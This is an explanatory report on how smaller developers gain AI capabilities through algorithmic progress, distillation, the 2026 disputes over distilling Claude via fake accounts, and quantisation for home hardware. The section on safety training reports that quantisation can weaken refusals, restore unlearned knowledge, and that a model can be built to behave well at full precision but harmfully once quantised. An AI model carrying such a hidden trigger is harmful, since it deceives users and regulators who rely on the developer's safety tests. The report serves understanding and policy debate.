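Ho considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might make up the difference. One is to invent better methods, though testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can also pay the most for researchers. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important advances in language models.

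A small developer could instead copy its rivals' methods, which has sometimes worked quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to the accuracy of AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. But large companies copy too, and a follower still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving.

The third way is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output. Ho thinks it favours followers the most and may narrow the gap severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

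Some improvements may even favour the large developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find out where past gains had come from. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

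The researchers then extended these trends to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain from all the improvements they considered. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this dependence on scale with a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

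If this pattern is general, a student or a small company has gained much less from a decade of research than the headline rates imply. The threshold calculation would also be too simple, because it applies the same yearly gain to large and small training runs. But the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that every gain helps small developers equally, but not to estimate how much less they gain.

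Someone who wants to misuse a model does not necessarily need to catch up with the leaders. If a model can already help a novice carry out a serious attack, it will still be able to do so after the frontier has moved on, unless defences have improved. The access effect is therefore enough for this kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their stronger models to build those defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

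### Whether small developers catch up

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has argued that small developers will come close to the leaders even though the leaders keep spending more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the finding that extra compute brings diminishing returns. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

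loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The comparison is between a "meek" developer, who always spends US$1,000, and a leader who starts at the same sum and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Better algorithms and cheaper chips help both equally, by a factor of 2.8 × 1.4 ≈ 3.9 a year.

If C₀ is the compute that both start with, the gap between them after t years is:

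gap = 1,070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − ((3.9 × 3.6)^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

If US$1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, the gap grows from zero to a peak of about 0.20 after a little more than three years. It then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because both developers are approaching the same limit of 1.7 and the leader, which gets close to it sooner, has little left to gain.

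By the tenth year the leader is spending more than US$300 million, which is realistic. By the twentieth it would have to spend over US$100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Its spending growth would have to slow before then, so the gap would close sooner than the formula predicts.

By the same reasoning, convergence is faster for people who only run models. If running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large. Training a model that size most efficiently takes about 100 times as much compute, because it also needs ten times as much data. If someone makes the model available, the user benefits from that training without paying for it.

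Real-world data partly support the idea that falling costs spread a capability. On a broad test of knowledge, the best models priced between US$0.50 and US$1 per million tokens have moved closer to the best models at any price. The evidence on training is weaker. The gap between small and large models, with size as a rough stand-in for training compute, has stayed the same or even grown.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), by the same group with new co-authors, limits the conclusion. It shows that whether small developers catch up depends on how one measures performance. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap always closes in the long run, because the follower keeps getting nearer to a limit that the leader cannot pass.

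If a performance measure has no upper limit, the gap between leader and follower usually remains. It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute, the gap widens, because the logarithm of the leader's compute rises by a larger fixed amount each year than the follower's.

The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a follower's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the leader's gets it right 99.9% of the time. On a task with five steps, they succeed about 95% and 99.5% of the time, which many users would barely notice. But the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to one half is:

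ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps for the follower

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 690 steps for the leader

The leader's model can handle tasks ten times as long. That is a very good reason to pay for it if someone wants a month of work done without supervision, but little reason if they only need a short piece of code checked. Similarly, in chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human player, so extra computing power only helps when one program plays another.

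Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities. Helping a user reproduce a known software flaw or follow a dangerous laboratory procedure mostly requires reaching a certain level of capability, and developers with small budgets may eventually reach it too. There is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly an attack can adapt to a defender, so the richest developers could keep their advantage in these areas. Export controls and other limits on compute would therefore only delay the first kind of capability, but might hold back the second for much longer.

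This distinction is more useful than a general forecast of whether small developers will catch up, but we can't use it to predict when they will. Even on a measure with an upper limit, the gap can grow for years before it starts to shrink, and that may be enough time to fix vulnerable software or prepare defenses against a biological attack.

The length of that delay depends partly on how much progress is public. Fogelson and colleagues note that if companies keep many of their methods secret, followers still catch up on limited measures as long as some shared progress continues, but they do so more slowly. In the example of the three budgets, if shared methods improved twofold a year instead of threefold, the company with US$1 million would wait 4.5 years for Capability X instead of 3.2, and the individual would wait about nine.

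## Training small models on the output of large ones

A small developer can gain a capability sooner by training its model on the output of a stronger one that someone else has already paid to train. In this method, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Some developers train the student to reproduce the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Others train it only on text that the teacher generates, which requires much less access to the teacher.

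### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) ÷ Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. To train a student on these probabilities, a developer repeats four steps:

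1. Run the same text through both models.
2. At each position, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token.
3. Calculate a loss, a single number for how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. Adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, leaving the teacher's weights alone.

A common choice of loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p_i × ln(p_i ÷ q_i)

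The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The loss is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a" and the vocabulary contains only three words.

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| rash | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 |
| **Loss** | | | **0.126** |

The next adjustment raises the student's score for "fever", lowers its score for "rash" and leaves its score for "cold" unchanged. Ordinary training on a document that continues with "fever" would lower the scores of both other words, although "cold" is also a sensible continuation. The teacher's probabilities therefore give the student more information per word than the document does.

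Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out this method in 2015. They also divided the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the student learns more about how the less likely words compare.

Probability matching normally requires the teacher's weights, because the provider of a closed model usually returns only text or, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The method is also easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. It therefore suits companies that distil their own models and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher. In 2025, Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks outsiders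 would find this version of distillation much harder to copy.

### Training on generated text

A developer who can only see the teacher's answers works differently:

1. Collect a large set of questions and tasks.
2. Have the teacher answer them, if possible with its step-by-step reasoning.
3. Throw out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict each token of the remaining answers.

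The loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token in the teacher's answer. If the teacher generated "fever" in the example, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. In a thousand attempts, the teacher would produce "fever" about 700 times, "cold" 200 times and "rash" 100 times. The student would learn the same probabilities, but only after seeing many answers.

"Distillation" used to mean only matching a teacher model's output probabilities, but most people now also use it for training on text the teacher generates. Training on generated text matters more for the spread of capabilities because it also works with closed models. The provider of a closed teacher still sees the developer's questions, but a developer with an open-weight teacher can do everything unobserved.

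### What DeepSeek-R1's students kept

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller distilled models. It used its own models to produce about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them. The table gives scores for four of the distilled models, all of which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, MATH is a larger collection of competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

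| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student performs closer to R1 than its size suggests, given that R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. On MATH, even the smallest student keeps most of R1's score. Some of that ability came from Alibaba, which had already trained the two smallest Qwen models heavily on mathematics. MATH also leaves little room for stronger models to score higher, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

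The models differ more on harder tests. The 1.5B student solves only about a third as many AIME problems as R1. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone scores 25%, and the 1.5B student's margin over guessing is only about a fifth of R1's. A small model can apparently learn to work through familiar kinds of problems step by step, but it has less room to store scientific knowledge and makes more mistakes in long arguments.

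Distillation also worked better for small models than reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) cites a comparison by DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across the tests and a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. The French company Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller advantage, 60.71 against 58.91.

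### Whether to copy the reasoning or just the answers

Reasoning text is 5 to 20 times as long as a plain answer, so teaching a student to reason takes more compute, as does using the student afterwards. The R1 scores don't reflect this extra compute. With the same budget, a developer could train a larger student on plain answers.

Boizard and colleagues tested whether it is better to train small models on answers written with or without reasoning. They had one open-weight teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer each question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, and compared them on 18 tests.

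Students trained on reasoning usually outscored students of the same size trained on plain answers. On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, a 3B student trained on reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly above a 14B student trained on plain answers. A 14B student trained on reasoning scored 74.7%, while the teacher scored 92.1%.

At equal compute, students trained on plain answers usually did better than students trained on reasoning. On general multiple-choice tests, a 7B student trained on plain answers did about as well as a 3B student trained on reasoning, and its training took a fifth of the compute. Training on reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Smaller students often produced long, aimless reasoning and got the answer wrong. Training on plain answers first, then on reasoning for the last 25 to 50% of the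 examples, worked well.

Training only on a large model's mathematical reasoning also weakened the general abilities of the smallest students. The student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 8.2% on general open-ended questions after this training, compared with 31.8% after training on plain answers to the same problems. The difference nearly disappeared for the student with 14 billion parameters. Copying a large model's reasoning in one subject is therefore not enough to produce a very small model with broad abilities.

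This study is an example of public money spreading a method. Boizard and colleagues used a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and had support from the government's France 2030 programme. They released their code and both sets of teacher answers, so developers anywhere can now train on that material without paying to run the teacher and without the supercomputer's operators knowing.

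More recently, Anthropic tested how much a student model gains from seeing a closed model's full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Hiding the details lowered the student's score, but a model that can fix more than 70% of these faults is still capable at programming.

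### How much compute distillation saves

The compute saved by training small models on R1's output varies widely by test. Ho estimates that matching these models' GPQA scores by ordinary pre-training would have taken several times as much compute, and matching their MATH scores at least a hundred times as much. A developer who needs a model for one narrow job may therefore save a great deal.

For broad abilities, the evidence suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3, a 2025 model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as the largest reduction that distillation could have produced. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people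 comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

One of these examples is about training data and the other about model size, and neither converts neatly into FLOP. GPT-5-mini may also look better in a short comparison than it would over a week of work. OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task depends on remembering facts. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities, and warns that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular tests.

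Distillation also cannot fully replace reinforcement learning for models that have to complete long tasks with software tools, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Ho cites. Such models need to learn from their own mistakes, which takes reinforcement learning in specially built practice environments. A small developer can copy the results of someone else's reinforcement learning, but will probably still have to do some of its own to come close to the teacher model's performance.

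### What a distillation run costs

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. With the rule of thumb for training compute, and the speed and price assumed for the compute grants, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student costs:

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

7.7 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 530 chip-hours

530 × US$2.50 ≈ US$1,300

A British Rapid Access award of 20,000 chip-hours would be enough for nearly 40 such runs. Training on the examples two or three times would raise each run's cost to between US$2,700 and US$4,000, still a small part of the award.

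Generating the teacher's answers can cost more than training on them. If R1 generated all 4 billion tokens, it would need about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at two operations for each parameter in use. That is less than the training run needs, but chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. If they ran at a tenth of their training speed, generation would take around 2,100 chip-hours and cost about US$5,000. Generation and one pass of training would together use 13% of a Rapid Access award.

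A commercial service that charged US$0.50 per million tokens would supply the same amount of text for US$2,000, and a published dataset is free. The text would cost US$100,000 from a closed model at US$25 per million tokens, which is more than the rental value of the whole award.

A small grant would cover even a much larger run. Ho estimates that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a 32B-parameter student model on that much text would take about 13,000 chip-hours, worth US$33,000.

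This assumes that the student model already exists. Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as DeepSeek's examples contained, and then given the weights away. EU law does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total either. The compute counted for the distillation run is therefore tiny, though the run depends on two very expensive models that other companies paid for.

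Like other small fine-tuning jobs, a run at this price is affordable without a grant. A grant matters more to researchers who need hundreds of runs to find out what works. For everyone else, the main constraint is access to a good teacher model or its outputs. A public programme that releases either could spread capabilities much further than one that pays to train the student model.

### The dispute over closed models

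On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

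Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and points out that leading companies routinely distil their own models. It objects to deception and to competitors copying its work. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since AI companies widely train on text generated by other models. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output, but this is only a rumour.

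In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic published higher figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists as follows.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
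|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a similar accusation that month. Their joint advisory named six companies and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also object that DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 leaves out data obtained through distillation.

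Some dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used these two for later models, but it could not have used them to train the original R1.

The exchange counts are weak evidence of how much the Chinese companies gained. They come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified them. Some of the use may have been ordinary work, since the agencies also say that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code to write software. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for US models, warns that a narrowing gap in test scores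 does not show what caused it. On its chart of a combined capability score, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The earliest campaigns that the agencies describe began in late 2024, so they can explain little of that narrowing. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025.

EconoTimes reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". The ministry has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times in June that distillation is common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying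 to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). His description of the technique is fair, but it does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

### What companies and governments have done since

Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the first distillation attempt, and restricted access to Claude's reasoning. The company estimates from early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing their business, and some legitimate developers had to update their software. Its filters block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

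If the estimate is right, a provider can make distillation much harder, at least for a while. But a distiller who loses access to Claude can turn to a less protected model, so Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences. The three security agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm a wrongly suspected customer more than a refusal would, because the customer would not know the answers had been altered.

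The US government has mostly issued warnings so far. By mid-October it had not put any of the developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A bipartisan bill introduced that month would have the national standards institute, NIST, write guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

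On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing companies that illicitly extract capabilities. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data. The committee says Chinese state policy and capital support the country's open-weight developers, so public money may have paid for some of the distillation. Such a subsidy would go to whole companies, making it much harder to trace to a particular model than a British or Canadian compute grant.

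The dispute also affects chip controls. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider distillation could make American limits on chip sales to China less effective. Anthropic, however, argues that extraction on this scale itself requires advanced chips. The cost example suggests that fine-tuning on the extracted text requires very few, since 100 chips can provide 13,000 chip-hours in less than six days. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process, because a company still needs far more chips to pre-train a good student and train it further with reinforcement learning.

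Better defences at American companies will do little about models that Chinese developers have already trained and released. Anyone who downloads such a model can train another model on its output, without needing an account that Anthropic could close.

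## Running large models on small hardware

Someone who downloads an open-weight model still needs a computer that can hold it. The model runs fastest if it fits entirely in a graphics card's memory, and a good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes (GB). A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for released models. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits so that a larger model fits on the same card.

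### How quantisation works

Most methods divide the parameters into small blocks and treat each block separately:

1. Find the largest number in the block, ignoring minus signs, and choose a scale that matches it to the highest available level.
2. Divide every number in the block by the scale and round the result to the nearest level.
3. Store the levels, along with one scale for the whole block.
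4. When the model runs, multiply each level by the scale to rebuild an approximate value.

Four bits can represent 16 levels. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and leaves one level unused. In the example below, the largest number (ignoring the minus sign) is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

| Original | Divided by the scale | Stored level | Rebuilt value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
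| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.17 | −1.7 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |

Each error is at most half the scale, or 0.05 here. That can still be large relative to a small number, and 0.06 comes back two-thirds too large. One unusually large parameter raises the scale, and therefore the maximum error, for its whole block. If the last number were −2.10, the scale would be 0.30 and the 0.06 would become zero. With smaller blocks, a large parameter affects fewer others, but more scales are needed.

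*Tied Trit-Planes* (2026) describes a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which packs 32 parameters and their shared scale into 17 bytes, or 4.25 bits per parameter. Its levels are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. They are closer together near zero, where most of a model's parameters lie.

Most people quantise a model after its developer has trained it, which requires little or no further training. The simplest method is plain rounding, as in the example. GPTQ, a more careful method, adjusts the remaining parameters as it rounds to compensate for the errors. SpQR keeps the most sensitive parameters at higher precision.

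A developer can also train a model to run at low precision. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training software simulates the rounding, so the parameters adapt to it. This costs more than quantising after training, which is therefore more common. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes a very large open-weight model from 2026, reports that the company trained the model this way from the fine-tuning stage onward. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by hudabey, points out that Moonshot released most of the parameters only in 4 bits. People who run Kimi K3 at 4 bits are therefore not using a degraded copy.

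### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's parameters is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 125 billion | 250 GB | 125 GB | 63 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB for overhead, and counts 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits, including the scales. By this estimate, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 26 GB, which fits on a 32 GB gaming card but not on a 24 GB one. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering, it needs about 35 GB, which is too much for either card, though some techniques reduce the working memory.

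Kimi K3 is far too big to run on small hardware. Even at 4 bits each, its parameters alone would fill 44 gaming cards with 32 GB of memory apiece. Moonshot's model page lists it for a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 GB each, so a server with eight of them has enough memory.

### Using only part of a model at a time

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. To process a token, each layer uses 16 of 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and the model as a whole uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At two operations per parameter, generating a token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations, 27 times fewer than the 5.6 × 10¹² needed if every parameter were used. The memory requirement does not fall, because the next token may need different experts and the computer must have all of them available.

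The experts do not all have to be on the graphics card, however, because software can keep some in ordinary memory or on disk and fetch them when needed. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, a free program that runs a 125-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on hardware that people may already own for gaming. According to *Beyond Expert Rankings* (2026), that model has 48 layers with 512 experts each and uses ten per layer, plus one that is always active. Each token therefore needs only about 2% of the experts.

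Fetching parameters from disk is slow. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports that a project ran a 1,500 GB model with only 25 GB of ordinary memory, but says it was slow. Kimi K3's active parameters take up 52 GB per token at 4 bits. If a fast drive that reads 7 GB a second had to fetch them all, it would take more than seven seconds per token, or about ten hours for a 5,000-token answer. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, but someone who wants a coding assistant could hardly work at such speeds.

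Computers with more memory are a better solution. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes new desktops and laptops for local AI with up to 128 GB of memory, enough for a 125-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Older machines can be useful too. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) used a 2022 Mac with 64 GB to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 as a coding agent. Boykis's impression, which was not based on measurements, was that its accuracy and speed were about 75% of a frontier model's.

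### Accuracy at fewer bits

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran more than 800 evaluations of quantised models for *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. They measured how much of its original score each model kept, after subtracting the score it would get by guessing. The table shows their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, quantised with GPTQ.

| Bits per parameter | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
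|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Quantizing a model to eight bits caused no measurable loss in performance, and quantizing to four bits caused little loss except in the smallest models. At three bits, the loss depended on the task and the method. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 90% of its score on common-sense questions but only about 77% on knowledge and on reasoning. Overall, it kept 91% of its score with SpQR but only 38% with plain rounding. At two bits, all the Qwen3 models in this comparison were nearly useless.

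Larger models hold up better under compression, partly because they amplify rounding errors less from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test at three bits in which the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fell from 73.7% to 59.2%, and the 70-billion version only from 79.0% to 77.0%. At three bits, the larger model took up about 26 GB and still beat the smaller one at 16 bits. Someone with enough memory may therefore do better with a heavily compressed large model than with an uncompressed small one.

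Reducing a model's numerical precision harms its arithmetic most. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems at 16 bits, 51% at four and 10% at three. Its score on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge fell much less, from 63% at 16 bits to 61% at four and 49% at three. A mistake in an early step of a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, and a question that only requires recalling a fact has fewer steps where a mistake can occur.

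*Towards Green AI* (2026) reports less favourable results for 4-bit models. Most of the 4-bit methods it tested lost a lot of accuracy on the majority of tasks, while 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5% of the original accuracy. The models it discusses, such as Llama 2 7B and Phi 3.5 Mini, are small and fairly old, which may explain much of why its 4-bit results are less favourable. A user who downloads a 4-bit file should still check how its maker produced it.

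A further problem is that quantisation can make newer reasoning models produce longer reasoning. Lian and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on six sets of reasoning and coding problems. It averaged 74.8% at 16 bits and between 74.1% and 77.3% at four bits, depending on the quantisation method. These differences mean little, because each set had at most 100 questions. But the four-bit versions produced 4 to 14% more reasoning with the better methods and 43% more with plain rounding. With the worst method, a 4-billion-parameter model at three bits produced nearly four times as much reasoning as the original.

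Four-bit parameters let the chip generate each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in these tests, but this does not always shorten the whole task. The small model took 292 seconds to finish one set of problems at four bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits. Home users can rely more on the saving in memory than on the saving in time.

### Effects on safety training

Quantisation can also weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters before and after quantisation. Of 11 versions made with GPTQ or a similar 4-bit method called AWQ, seven refused harmful requests less often, by 12 to 68 percentage points. The quality of their ordinary answers had barely fallen or had even improved, so checking quality alone would have missed the change.

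The results were much better for GGUF, a file format used by many programs that run models at home. Refusal rates changed by less than three points at four to eight bits, but by as much as 16 points at two bits. Hobbyists who download 4-bit GGUF files probably get a model that keeps most of its original safety training, at least if the model is small, though Kadadekar does not consider any of these versions safe enough to skip testing. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that quantisation sometimes makes a model refuse more, and that 4-bit versions can be as trustworthy as the original.

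Quantisation may bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had unlearned. Unlearning may change the parameters so slightly that rounding them undoes it. Kadadekar cites another study showing that someone can deliberately publish a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantises it.

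Criminals have less need of these side effects, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The side effects matter more to ordinary users and to regulators who rely on a developer's safety tests. If the developer tested the 16-bit model, the results may not apply to the 4-bit version that people run.

### How far home computers are behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It assumed that each parameter took 4 bits, so Nvidia's RTX 4090 could hold a model with up to 28 billion parameters and the newer RTX 5090, which cost less than US$2,500, could hold one with up to 40 billion. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025.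 OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Its figures fit that warning, with an average lag of six to seven months on two tests and a combined index, but 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The scores also came from leaderboards and developers' reports, which probably did not use the 4-bit versions, so they may not reflect all of the loss from quantisation.

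Epoch AI's list of its work on open models showed no update of this study by late November 2026, but its capability index allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of 144 for a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026. In Epoch AI's record of frontier models, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025. The lag is therefore about 11 months, though the scores are uncertain by a couple of points, so it could be a few months shorter or longer.

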